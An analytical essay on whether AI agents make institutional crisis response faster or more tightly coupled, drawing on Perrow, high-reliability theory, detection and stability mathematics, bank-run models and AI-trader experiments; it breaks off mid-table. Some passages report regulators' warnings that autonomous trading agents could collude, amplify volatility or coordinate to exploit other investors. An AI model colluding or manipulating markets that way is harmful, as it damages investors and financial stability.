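# AI Assistance in Crises: Faster Collective Response or Tighter Coupling?

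## The question and the terms it needs

Crisis response is the work institutions do from the first sign of a sudden threat until it is under control. Central banks do it when markets fall, hospitals when an infection spreads, and armies when a radar picks up something unexpected. Software has long done part of this work, and AI agents are starting to do more of it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses "agent" to mean a language model running in a loop in which it plans a step, acts and observes the outcome.

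Speed can save lives. On 24 June 2026, two earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 struck Venezuela. Google's alert system, which uses the motion sensors in Android phones as a seismic network, sent 11.4 million warnings, which arrived between a few seconds and two minutes before the strongest shaking. More than 2,000 people died, but Simon (2026) estimates in *The smartphone system that detected seismic activity and saved lives in Venezuela* that the warnings saved perhaps several hundred.

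Speed can also deepen a crisis. On 6 May 2010 a mutual fund company set a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace of 9% of recent trading volume. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) explains that the program's first sales raised volume, which made it sell faster. At the worst point, high-speed firms were passing the same contracts back and forth among themselves. They traded 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but bought only about 200 on net, according to the official figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

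The question is when faster tools make a group of institutions better at handling a crisis, and when they tie those institutions together so closely that a single mistake or reaction spreads to all of them.

### Where the time goes

Decision latency is the time from the first available signal of a crisis to an institution's action. It has five stages, and AI tools shorten some far more than others.

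- Detect: AI models are uncovering large numbers of software flaws that banks and their suppliers must now patch, according to Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, a speech by the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability.
- Interpret: trading firms use autonomous AI mostly for research and other lower-risk tasks, so it helps them work out what a signal means before anyone trades on it.
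- Decide: in online commerce, AI agents mainly recommend a purchase and a person carries it out. Payment companies are working to automate that last step.
- Coordinate: after the Venezuelan earthquakes the Pacific Disaster Center placed analysts and its DisasterAWARE software inside relief missions, and its first estimate put 13.5 million people in the shaking zone. This is the weakest of the five as an example of AI, since Goering (2026), in *Saving lives during Venezuela’s twin earthquake catastrophe*, credits rapid analysis and systems that can exchange data.
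- Act: at Chinese quantitative funds, which trade by computer model, risk controls force sales in a falling market.

When one stage of a response speeds up, work queues at the next. Breeden gives the example of software patches. Once a supplier releases a patch, attackers can use it to work out the flaw it fixes, so a bank that installs it late may be worse off than before anyone found the flaw. Finding flaws faster therefore helps only if banks, suppliers, energy companies and telecoms also install patches faster. Work also queues for the person who approves each action, known as a human in the loop, and Breeden thinks it unrealistic to rely on one for everything agents do.

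Some of the delay is also useful, because evidence is still coming in. A fault takes time to rupture, and until it finishes nobody can say precisely how large the earthquake will be, so an alert sent in the first seconds relies on a guess about size. The developers of the phone system accept this because a late warning is useless to the people nearest the fault. A central bank deciding whether a lender is insolvent might instead wait for more evidence.

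### Complexity and coupling

How much harm a hasty action does depends on the system in which it is taken. The best-known account of this comes from the Yale sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. *Accidents, Normal*, his later encyclopedia entry, sorts systems along two dimensions.

The first is interactive complexity. In a complex system, parts sit close together, one component serves several others, feedback loops connect subsystems, and operators must infer what is happening from indirect readings, so failures can combine in ways no designer foresaw. In a linear system, such as an assembly line, a breakdown in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end.

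The second dimension, coupling, is how quickly and strongly a change in one part of a system forces changes in others. Coupling is tight when there is little slack between the parts. In Perrow's list, a tightly coupled process cannot wait, its steps come in a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and the only buffers and substitutes are those that designers built in beforehand. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. A dam is tightly coupled but linear. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can find a substitute for an absent teacher and can retract or delay a mistaken decision.

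Perrow's argument that tight coupling leaves no time to recover depends on the system also being complex. Two or more small failures interact in a way nobody expected, and because the system is complex, the operators do not understand at first what is happening. In a loosely coupled system they could stop, investigate and try something else, but in a tightly coupled one the next step follows anyway and carries the disturbance with it. Perrow adds, in a passage of his book reproduced by How We Learn Reading Room (2022), that operators and safety systems may make matters worse, since for a while no one knows what the problem really is.

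Three Mile Island followed this course. Perrow counts four failures there, three of which had happened before, and each of which the staff could have handled easily on its own. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators followed their training, which made things worse. Over half the core melted. Someone who arrived about two hours into the accident saw what the others had missed, which kept the rest of the core from melting. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, even though they are rare, and concludes that society should redesign some systems or give them up.

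One trait of loosely coupled systems is that they allow delay. When every institution took a day to respond, each one's slowness gave the others slack, though nobody had planned it. AI tools that cut the response time from a day to a minute remove that slack, even if each tool works perfectly.

Perrow also raises a dilemma about who should decide. Tight coupling requires central control, because events move fast and only the people at the top can see the whole system, but complexity requires local control, because only the people closest to the equipment can make sense of a strange combination of small failures. A fast AI system with access to all the data would meet the first requirement, but Perrow's theory gives no reason to assume it would understand a combination of failures that has never occurred before.

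### The high-reliability reply

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, observed instead that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems for years with hardly a serious accident. The group studied American nuclear aircraft carriers, the air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Roberts proposed calling an organisation a high-reliability organisation if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not.

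Their explanation is the organisations' habits. These organisations train constantly, study their own near misses and make safety a goal at every level. They treat a small anomaly as a symptom of something larger and distrust simple explanations. In routine work they follow the chain of command, but in an emergency authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, regardless of rank. This last habit is an answer to Perrow's dilemma because it lets the same organisation be centralised in routine work and decentralised in an emergency.

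The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the United States' nuclear weapons system. According to Perrow, who was a party to the dispute, Sagan found the high-reliability account wanting and later argued that backup safety devices can do more harm than good. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* criticises both schools and calls Perrow's "unnecessarily pessimistic". Perrow also conceded that new rules on separation and narrower routes had loosened the coupling in air traffic control. So looser coupling may explain part of what looks like skill in the Berkeley cases, but a good safety record alone cannot show how much.

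The harder problem in applying high reliability to AI is that the concept describes a single organisation. Trading agents from rival banks cannot rehearse together as an aircraft carrier's crew can, and neither bank's managers have authority over both agents. Reid and colleagues argue that when agents from different organisations interact, failures can arise between them that no single organisation's controls can address.

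### Fast, alike, and in reaction to one another

Discussions of AI in crises often fail to distinguish between institutions acting quickly, acting alike, and responding to one another's actions. These can occur separately.

Sprinklers in a large building respond quickly and independently. Each head opens when the air around it gets hot enough, so a faulty one soaks a single room while the others stay shut.

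In the year 2000 problem, a vast number of computers around the world shared the same flaw because they stored the year as two digits. But everyone knew the date years ahead, so engineers had time to repair much of the code, and the failures that remained stayed isolated. Perrow, who had feared something worse, took this as evidence that "the world is not as tightly coupled as many of us thought".

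As an example of a fast case with mutual reactions, suppose ten funds each run a program that sells when the price has dropped 2%, and each sale lowers the price by another half a percentage point. A chance drop of 2% sets off all ten, and their sales take off about 5 points more. Any program with a trigger between 2% and 7% now sells as well. No fund had bad information, and each followed its own rule correctly, but their own sales caused most of the fall. A regulator who tested the ten programs one by one would find nothing wrong with them. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) calls such behaviour emergent, meaning that it arises from the interaction and nobody can deduce it from any component alone.

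The Venezuelan phone alerts were fast and alike, but they involved no mutual reaction, because people running into the street don't affect the fault. Their particular danger is correlated error, mistakes that several actors make together because they share data, models or rules. One false alarm would reach millions of people at once. The system's builders had to work on this problem because thunder can also shake many phones over a wide area.

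When agencies' errors are correlated, there may be no agency left to catch a warning that the others miss. Suppose ten agencies each miss one warning in ten. If their misses are independent, all ten will miss the same warning once in ten billion times. If all ten rely on one model and miss exactly the warnings it misses, they will all miss one warning in ten. Testing any single agency would not reveal the difference, because its miss rate is the same in both cases.

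Correlated error can come from monoculture, in which many actors rely on the same few models or the same software. It can also arise when institutions build their own tools but feed them the same data or set the same limits. Herding means ignoring one's own information to imitate others. Two people who run outside because both their phones sounded an alert are acting alike, but they are not herding. A third person is herding if she has good reason to think the building is safe but runs because her neighbours are running. Financial regulators tend to use "herding" for both kinds of behaviour. The distinction matters because giving every bank a different model reduces correlated error but does little to stop a bank from ignoring its own model's answer to follow other banks.

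Actors also don't have to be similar to react to one another. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports a finding by Wharton's Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein that informed AI speculators could coordinate to exploit investors who behave quite differently and simply follow price moves.

Damping is anything that makes each reaction smaller than the last. In the example of the ten funds, a patient buyer who steps in after a 3% fall would supply it. A circuit breaker, a rule that automatically halts or limits activity once a threshold is crossed, would also supply it. South Korea's stock exchange stopped trading for 20 minutes under such a rule on 23 June 2026, a day when its main index fell 9.99%.

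### Three positions

One view is that fast machine responses stabilise a system, because a disturbance is easiest to correct while it is small. Chinese quantitative fund managers took this view in July 2026, when critics blamed them for violent swings in technology shares. They replied that their programs have no emotions and so act as a stabiliser in a panic. The case for speed is stronger in cyber security, because attackers will move quickly whether or not defenders do.

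Others hold that speed is destabilising because it removes the time in which someone would have caught a mistake. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November 2026 that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund gave a similar warning in July, according to *Flash Crash durch KI-Integration* (2026). Both warnings are forecasts, and Breeden says trading firms still keep such agents mostly to lower-risk tasks.

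A third position is that the effect depends on what the actors have in common and whether anyone can undo the action. Huxiu's *跌停潮之后* (2026), an analysis of the Chinese episode first published by the *Economic Observer*, argues that quantitative funds did not start the fall. In ordinary markets, many of their programs buy what others are selling, which steadies prices. In extreme markets, forced sales by risk controls overwhelm that buying. Because the funds trade on similar statistical signals and set similar risk limits, they squeezed weeks of adjustment into a few trading days. Reversibility matters just as much, because most people lose only a few minutes to a false earthquake alarm, but a missile launched in error cannot be recalled.

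The third position is the easiest to agree with, but it can be tested only if someone says in advance which shared element matters, how much of it is too much, and which actions count as reversible. Otherwise, after any event, an analyst can point to something the actors shared. The first two positions are less opposed than they sound, because the first fits threats that come from outside, like an earthquake or a hacker, and the second fits threats that the responders partly create themselves.

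### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models can show that a given combination of speed and similarity must amplify a shock, but not whether real institutions fit the assumptions. Simulations and laboratory studies let researchers change one feature at a time. The Bank of England is using this approach with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which aspects of an AI agent's design drive herding. These methods are limited because simulated traders have no money to lose and no boss to answer to. War games show how real people reason under staged pressure, but they usually have few players and never involve real casualties.

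Records of real events have the stakes that the other methods lack, but they also mislead. Perrow points out that investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident tend to blame them, while no one visits the plants that had both and ran without trouble. A record without disasters is misleading too. After the 1984 Bhopal gas disaster, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. None coincided with the combination of wind, crowding and lack of warning that made Bhopal so deadly.

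Successes are just as hard to measure. Mostafa Mousavi, who works on Google's earthquake alerts, says in Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives* (2026) that Google's user survey about the alerts reaches only people who received one.

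## What mathematical models predict

### The worth and the price of speed

Acting faster helps most when a harm keeps growing until someone stops it. Suppose the number of infections doubles every three days until the health authority acts, then stops growing. If the authority takes nine days to act, cases double three times, to eight times the original number. If it takes three days, they double once. Cutting decision latency from nine days to three therefore leaves a quarter as many cases.

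Responding faster helps little once latency is short compared with the doubling time. Cutting latency from three days to one hour would roughly halve the harm again, but cutting it from one hour to one minute would remove only about 1% of what is left. The second cut would matter much more against a computer worm that doubles every ten minutes, because the worm grows 64-fold in an hour. The benefit of AI tools thus depends on how fast the threat grows and how quickly the institution already responds.

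This arithmetic assumes a constant growth rate and an action that works at once. The second assumption doesn't affect the ratio between the totals. If a quarantine needs four more days to take effect, both totals rise but the ratio is still one to four. A more worrying assumption is that the outbreak is real, because acting earlier means acting on less evidence, and some early alarms will be false.

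Quickest-detection theory, a branch of statistics, studies how soon a watcher can detect a change in a stream of data while keeping false alarms rare. Its central result comes from a 1971 paper by Gary Lorden, a Caltech mathematician. Much of his early work on the problem grew out of collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024, *Beyond boundaries*).

The standard method, CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), is older; E. S. Page devised it for quality control. It keeps a running score. Each new observation adds the logarithm of how many times likelier it is in a crisis than in normal times, so the score rises when the observation is more typical of a crisis and falls when it is less typical. The score never drops below zero, so a long quiet spell can't delay a later alarm. The alarm goes off when the score crosses a set threshold.

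Before the change the score tends to drift down, and afterwards it tends to climb at a steady average rate. That rate is the information in the data, measured in nats (one nat of evidence makes a crisis about 2.7 times as likely, relative to normality, as it was before). To keep false alarms rare, the threshold has to be about the logarithm of the average time between them. Dividing the height of the climb by its speed gives the delay:

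delay ≈ ln(time between false alarms) ÷ (information per unit of time)

Lorden proved that Page's method achieves this delay and that no method can do meaningfully better when false alarms are rare. George Moustakides later proved that Page's method is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure, which judges a method by its worst case (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012, *Quickest Change Detection*).

Suppose a hospital network tolerates one false alarm per 10,000 hours, or about one every fourteen months. Its detection threshold is then the natural logarithm of 10,000, or about 9.2. If its data supply half a nat of evidence an hour, it will detect an outbreak after about 18 hours. To detect one in nine hours with the same data, its managers must halve the threshold to 4.6, the logarithm of 100. False alarms then become a hundred times as common, with one every 100 hours, or about every four days.

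The detection delay grows only logarithmically with the average time between false alarms, so going from one false alarm per 10,000 hours to one per 100,000 adds less than five hours. An institution that already reacts quickly can greatly reduce false alarms by waiting slightly longer, provided the harm doesn't double several times during the added wait.

Only more information shortens the delay without causing more false alarms, and it can come from a cleaner signal or from pooling sources. If readings follow a bell curve and a crisis shifts their average, the information in each reading grows with the square of the shift relative to the noise, so halving the noise cuts the delay to a quarter. In an example from Veeravalli and Banerjee, the average shifts by a tenth of the noise, which is too little to see in a plot of the data, and a good algorithm needs about 500 observations to detect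 it. If an outbreak hits ten hospitals at the same time and their readings are independent, together they supply ten times the information of one hospital and detect the outbreak in a tenth of the time.

Pooling information is harder in practice because hospitals and banks often send a summary or a verdict instead of raw data. According to Veeravalli and Banerjee, finding the best way to combine such messages is intractable even in very simple versions of the problem. Sources that share noise also add less information than independent ones.

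AI can help here by extracting more information from data that people could not read fast enough, such as doctors' free-text notes, but it cannot extract more than the data contain. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies Lorden's bound to detecting when a language model starts to make things up, measuring time in tokens, the word fragments that the model writes one by one. A detector that could directly observe whether each token was sound would gather about 4.6 nats of information per token and need only about one token to detect the change. Real detectors must infer this from indirect features, so they gather less information per token and take longer.

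The same work stresses that the false-alarm rate applies to each step, so a rate per token and a rate per document differ by a factor of the document's length. Similarly, if a crisis-centre tool checks a feed every minute instead of every hour, with the same error rate per check, it raises sixty times as many false alarms a day. If the feed updates only once an hour, the extra checks bring no new information.

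The basic version of the theory assumes that observations are independent and that the watcher knows what the data look like both in normal times and in a crisis. The normal pattern is easier to learn, because crises are rare and leave plenty of time to study it. For crises, Lorden designed a method that estimates the size of the change as data arrive. When false alarms are very rare, it detects the change nearly as fast as a method given the size in advance. It must store all past data, and its user must still specify the family of changes to look for, which may not include an unfamiliar kind of crisis.

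Another assumption is that the alarm does not affect what the watcher is measuring. That is true of an earthquake but not of a market, where sales triggered by an alarm lower prices and so seem to confirm the alarm.

### Many actors correcting the same problem

Responses to a crisis can make it worse even when every alarm is true and everyone wants to help. Suppose a region is short of 1,000 oxygen cylinders, and eight relief agencies each respond by sending 30% of the shortage, or 300 cylinders. If they all do so on the same day, 2,400 arrive and the region has 1,400 too many. Each agency then responds to the surplus by taking back 30% of it, or 420. Together they remove 3,360, which leaves the region short of 1,960. The shortage has almost doubled, although each agency tried to correct only 30% of it.

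The quantity that matters is aggregate gain, the total correction that all actors together apply to a deviation, as a multiple of that deviation. Here it is 8 × 0.3 = 2.4. If x(t) is the deviation at step t, G the aggregate gain and d the age of the data in steps, then

x(t+1) = x(t) − G × x(t−d)

With fresh data, d is zero and each step multiplies the deviation by 1 − G. If G is between 0 and 1, the deviation shrinks smoothly. If G is between 1 and 2, the actors overshoot each time, but by less and less. If G is above 2, the swings grow. In the cylinder example, G is 2.4, so each step multiplies the deviation by −1.4, and 1,000 becomes −1,400 and then 1,960.

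Using data that are one step old halves the tolerable gain G, from 2 to 1. With this delay, a solution in which the deviation is multiplied by λ at every step must satisfy λ² = λ − G. The two roots of this equation have product G. When G exceeds 1/4, they are complex numbers of equal size, √G, so the deviation oscillates, and the oscillations shrink only if G is below 1.

In general, the deviation dies out if and only if G lies between 0 and 2cos(dπ/(2d+1)). Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0*, credits this upper limit to two earlier proofs. Levin and May (1976) published one of them in a population biology journal, in *A note on difference-delay equations*.

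| Age of the data, in steps | Limit on aggregate gain | Most actors, each correcting 30%, that stay under it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 24 | 0.06 | none |

AI tools can move an institution up or down this table. If they bring in data sooner and people act as often as before, the data are fewer steps old and the limit rises. Speeding up the action but not the data is dangerous because it lowers the limit. Suppose reports take a day to arrive, and an agency that used to act once a day now acts every hour. Its data were one step old and are now 24 steps old. Correcting 30% per action was well within the limit before, but now the agency acts 24 times before it sees the effect of its first action, so 30% is far over the limit even if no other agency responds.

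A group acting on old data can recover by making each action smaller. For long delays, the limit on the size of each action, multiplied by the age of the data, approaches π/2, or about 1.6. This means that the corrections actors make while they wait for news of the first one can total at most about 1.6 times the deviation.

Taking turns also works. If the first agency sends 300 cylinders, the second sees a shortage of 700 and sends 210, the third sees 490, and so on. After all eight have acted, 58 cylinders are missing, about 6% of the original shortage. But at one round a day this takes eight days, during which a harm that doubles every three days grows about sixfold. If a tool can cut each round to ten minutes, all eight take 80 minutes. Fast tools can therefore make the response both quick and steady if they act one at a time and check each result.

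Agencies could also divide the job. If eight agencies respond and each sends an eighth of the shortage, the gain is 1 and the shortage is gone in one step. This requires each agency to know how many others are responding. If sixteen respond and each still sends an eighth, the gain is 2, and the region alternates forever between a shortage of 1,000 and a surplus of 1,000.

Slow institutions often act one after another without planning to, which gives them room to adjust to one another. If eight agencies take between one and eight days to respond, the later ones usually see what the earlier ones have done. If all eight respond within seconds, they all act before the first truck has left the depot and have little chance to take each other's responses into account.

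The gain must also stay above zero for a deviation to settle. When it is negative, actors push the deviation further instead of correcting it, as the ten funds with price triggers did when they sold because the price had dropped. Fresher data does not fix this. The sign of the gain depends on the balance between actors who correct a deviation and actors who amplify it. If buyers correct half of a fall at each step while forced sellers add 60% to it, G is −0.1 and the fall grows by 10% a step. The gain changes sign in Huxiu's account of the Chinese quantitative funds, which steadied prices in ordinary markets until risk controls forced them to sell.

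Crises also rarely involve a single quantity, and Matsunaga extends the limit to two linked quantities. In one of the cases, too much of the first pushes the second down, while too much of the second pushes the first up. The stronger this cross-effect, the lower the limit. At a strength of 60 degrees on Matsunaga's scale of 0 to 90, the limit drops from 2 to 1 for fresh data and from 1 to 0.35 for data one step old. So actors who would be safe managing one quantity may be unsafe when their corrections also affect another.

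The model's main weakness is that everything in it is proportional. An agency with 500 cylinders in stock cannot send 600, so real swings would eventually stop growing. The actors also never learn, whereas a sensible agency would telephone the others after one surplus before taking anything back. The model is best read as a warning about the first few rounds, before anyone understands what is going on, which may take only minutes with automated tools.

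### Runs

The relief agencies all want the shortage to end, but each depositor in a bank run wants to withdraw before the others. Every withdrawal gives the remaining depositors a stronger reason to withdraw. Economists call this strategic complementarity, where one actor's move makes the same move more attractive to others.

In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) modeled such a run with human and AI investors. They adapted a framework called a global game, in which people each have a slightly different view of the situation and must decide without knowing what others will do.

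In the model, each investor either runs or stays. The system has a resilience between 0 and 1, and a crisis happens if the share of investors who run exceeds it. Staying costs c and pays b if there is no crisis, so an investor who stays gains b − c without a crisis and loses c in one. Running yields zero either way. With c = 1 and b = 2, an investor who stays gains 1 or loses 1.

Nobody knows the exact resilience. Each investor gets a private, slightly wrong reading of it and runs if the reading is below some cut-off. The critical resilience follows from the beliefs of an investor whose reading is exactly at the cut-off. She knows that everyone with a lower reading will run, but she has no idea how her reading ranks among the others, so she treats every share of runners from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If the critical resilience is 0.5, she therefore sees a 50% chance that too few investors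 will run to cause a crisis. More generally, her estimated probability of no crisis equals the critical resilience.

For an investor exactly at the cut-off, running and staying must be worth the same. Staying is worth b times the chance that the system survives, minus c. Setting this to zero gives a critical resilience of c/b. With c = 1 and b = 2, a crisis occurs whenever resilience is below 0.5. A system with a resilience of 0.4 could survive if a third of investors ran, but it fails because too many expect it to fail and run.

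Speed enters as the chance of getting out. An AI investor who runs always succeeds, while a human succeeds only with probability p and otherwise ends up in the same position as someone who stayed. If m is the share of AI investors and everyone tries to leave, the share that gets out is (1 − m)p + m. The investor on the cut-off now considers every amount of successful withdrawal between zero and this maximum equally likely. Her break-even chance of safety is still c/b, because a failed attempt to run costs her nothing compared with staying. The critical resilience becomes

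(c/b) × [(1 − m)p + m]

With c/b = 0.5 and p = 0.6, a crisis occurs when resilience is below 0.30 in a market without AI, 0.40 when half the investors are AI, and 0.50 when all of them are. If all resilience levels from 0 to 1 were equally likely, the chance of a crisis would rise from 30% without AI to 50% when all investors are AI.

In this model, AI adds fragility by removing the damping that slow humans provide. In the market with no AI, four in ten humans who try to leave can't, and the money they are forced to keep in helps the system stand. Anything else that helped humans leave would have the same effect as AI. If there were no AI investors and a better banking app raised p from 0.6 to 0.9, the critical resilience would be 0.45, the same as if three quarters of the investors had become AI. Where humans can already get out almost as reliably as machines, AI's speed has almost no effect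 in the model.

In Danielsson and Uthemann's model, more accurate readings from AI make investors' behaviour more extreme on either side of the critical resilience. They do not change the critical resilience itself, because its formula does not include the size of the errors. In the version with c/b = 0.5 where everyone can get out, if readings are off by up to 0.2 in either direction, a quarter of investors run needlessly at a resilience of 0.6, and three quarters run at 0.4. If readings are off by at most 0.02, nobody runs at 0.6 and everybody runs at 0.4.

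The market with accurate readings is calmer while it is healthy but gives less warning as it weakens. When resilience falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the share of participants who run rises from 47.5% to 52.5% with poor readings and from 25% to 75% with accurate ones. A supervisor watching withdrawals for early signs of trouble would see much more in the market with poor readings.

Common signals can instead leave the model without a single prediction. The argument for a single critical resilience relied on the investor at the cut-off having no idea how others would act. If everyone also sees a public signal that is accurate enough compared with their private ones, each can guess what the others believe. Then two outcomes can both be self-fulfilling at the same resilience. Everybody may stay because they expect others to stay, or run because they expect others to run. Danielsson and Uthemann think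 AI makes this more likely because firms' systems have similar designs and learn from overlapping data sold by vendors such as Bloomberg, LSEG and S&P Global. They argue that even a small, coordinated piece of misinformation might then tip a market into a run. That is plausible, but they do not use the model to work out how small it could be.

They also find that AI can stabilise markets. They expect it to reduce day-to-day volatility but make extreme events worse, and say much depends on how well prepared the authorities are. The model supports part of this, because better readings prevent needless withdrawals when resilience is high. The rest is judgement, and the model has no daily prices and therefore no volatility.

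The paper assumes that AI has more precise readings, but it also argues that AI performs worst in crises because every crisis differs from those in the training data. If so, the readings would be accurate in calm markets and poor just before a run. That would bring back needless withdrawals, though under the model's formula it would not change the critical resilience.

Nobody in the model can buy. In real markets, falling prices attract bargain hunters, who may stop a run on their own, and the paper notes that buying assets sold in panic can be the best response to a manageable shock. Investors in the model also decide only once, so they can't learn from the first hour, change their minds or return. The model doesn't represent time, and "faster" means only "more likely to get out", so the paper's warning that crises lasting days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours does not come from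 the model. No one has measured p, c/b or AI's share of investors for a real market, so the figures of 0.30 and 0.50 indicate the direction of the effect but not its size. The paper's proposals, such as central-bank lending that starts automatically, depend on the same assumptions.

### Errors in common

The critical resilience c/b came from a model in which investors' errors were independent. We can use simple statistics to estimate how much protection independence gives and how quickly that protection disappears.

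Suppose N forecasters each estimate how bad a crisis will be, with errors of the same typical size, and society relies on the average. If their errors are independent, the variance of the average (its typical squared error) is 1/N of one forecaster's. If each pair of errors has correlation r, the overlap adds up. There are N individual variances and N(N − 1) pairings, each contributing r times as much, and the variance of the average comes to [1 + (N − 1)r]/N of one forecaster's. So the group is only as good as a smaller number of independent forecasters, the effective number:

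N / [1 + (N − 1)r]

| Correlation r | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | 1,000 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 100 forecasts is about as accurate as averaging two independent ones, and adding 900 more barely helps. However large the group, the effective number of independent forecasters cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. A regulator who counts the firms in a market therefore learns little about how well their errors cancel out. The correlation matters far more, and one way to estimate it for AI traders is to run them in simulated markets.

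An average can still hide the worst days. Suppose 100 models each err independently on one day in ten, except that on one day in a thousand their shared data feed breaks and all of them are wrong. The correlation between any two is only about 0.009, and the formula gives a reassuring effective number of 53. Yet all 100 fail together about once every three years, which would practically never happen if they were independent. Correlation measured in quiet times is a poor guide to this risk because the shared failure hasn't happened yet.

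The formula also applies only where errors average out, as they may in a market price. In some systems a single mistake is enough to cause a disaster. If ten military warning centres could each order a launch, and each had a 1% chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one false launch order would be nearly 10% if their errors were independent and 1% if they all made the same errors. Giving institutions different models to make their errors less correlated therefore raises the risk where one error can cause harm, but lowers it where harm occurs only if every institution errs, as when all the centres miss a real attack.

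*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) considers AI agents that buy goods for people and sometimes misjudge what those people want. Market prices will still reflect what people truly want if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. If agents favour certain marketplaces, or someone manipulates them, prices will no longer reflect those wants. Adding more agents would not help, because a shared bias doesn't shrink as the group grows.

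Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared model can be worse even on ordinary days, whereas most discussions of monoculture describe it as better on ordinary days and worse in a rare shock. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

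These figures, calculated for one version of their model, show how this can go wrong. Three candidates are worth 1, 0.5 and 0. A human evaluator ranks the best one first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 59% of the time. If both firms use humans, each hires someone worth 0.621 on average. If one firm switches to the algorithm, its average rises to 0.636 and its rival's falls to 0.615. The rival then does better by switching too, which leaves both firms at 0.617, lower than when they both used the less accurate human evaluators.

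This happens because, when both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets whoever the algorithm ranked second. If the algorithm overrated someone, that mistake affects both choices. An independent evaluator judges the remaining candidates separately. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can slow all drivers down. Something similar could happen to two health agencies choosing which experimental drugs to test in an epidemic, if the second can't test the same drug as the first.

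The losses they report are small. With three candidates of random quality and errors that follow a bell curve, the total can be about 4% lower than with human evaluators. In one of their examples, with three firms and four candidates, the result per firm is 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. The effect requires the algorithm to be only somewhat better than the humans; if it is much better, everyone gains from sharing it. The effect also depends on the kind of error. Under one standard model of ranking, sharing makes no difference, and with 15 candidates and another kind of error, the second firm does better by using the same ranking as the first. The best mix of humans and algorithm follows no simple rule. When Kleinberg and Raghavan computed it for five firms choosing in a fixed order, every pattern that began with the algorithm was best for some levels of accuracy.

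*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that firms choosing their sources of advice selfishly always achieve at least half of the best possible total value, however many firms and sources there are. If candidates worth at least half of the best total are hired by firms that choose earlier than the firms that would hire them in the best arrangement, their value still counts toward the total. Otherwise, candidates worth more than half of the best total are still available when the firms that would hire them in the best arrangement choose, and those firms could get that much value by changing their source of advice. Since no firm gains by changing, the firms must already be doing at least as well.

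The paper calls this result reassuring, and for hiring it probably is. The proof requires that each source of advice be at least as likely to put two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. The guarantee weakens when advice is biased. If the right order can be as little as half as likely as the wrong one, the best possible total may be up to five times what the firms achieve. With no limit on the bias, the gap can grow in proportion to the number of firms. By this measure, bias in a shared model is a greater danger than firms' reliance on the same model.

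The guarantee also assumes that no candidate has negative value, meaning that even the worst hire does no harm. In a crisis, the wrong action often does harm, as when a city evacuates people into the path of a storm. When Kleinberg and Raghavan allowed negative values, they found cases where the best possible total value is positive but the total with the shared algorithm is negative.

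## Laboratory and simulation studies of AI traders

Mathematical models rest on an assumption about how similar traders are. Economists have begun to test that assumption by letting AI programs trade in artificial markets, where the experimenter knows what the asset is really worth. The results appear to conflict. In some experiments AI traders ignore the crowd far more often than people do, while in others they move together, and more so as the AI models get better.

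### A game about following the crowd

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) gave four language models a trading game that 32 finance professionals in London had earlier played for money. Eight players trade an asset that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. Each player gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time, where white suggests 100 and blue suggests 0. In every round, the players state what they would do after seeing each color. A computer then picks one player to buy, sell or pass.

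The price starts at 50, and after each trade the computer resets it to the asset's expected value, given the trades so far. If the first trade is a purchase, the price rises to 70, because the buyer has presumably seen white.

In one version of the game, everyone knows that the signals are real. The price already reflects everything that earlier trades revealed, so a player should always follow her own signal. If the price is 70 after one purchase and she sees blue, her signal cancels the earlier white one, so the asset is worth 50 to her and she should sell.

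In the game with uncertain news, the computer that sets the price assigns only a 15% chance that any news has arrived, so it treats most trades as noise and moves the price slowly. A player who holds a signal knows that news has arrived. After two purchases the price has risen only to about 58, but even a player who sees blue can infer two white signals against her one blue, which makes the asset worth about 69. It is therefore profitable for her to herd, ignoring her own signal and buying.

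| What players did | Certain news: people | Certain news: AI | Uncertain news: people | Uncertain news: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
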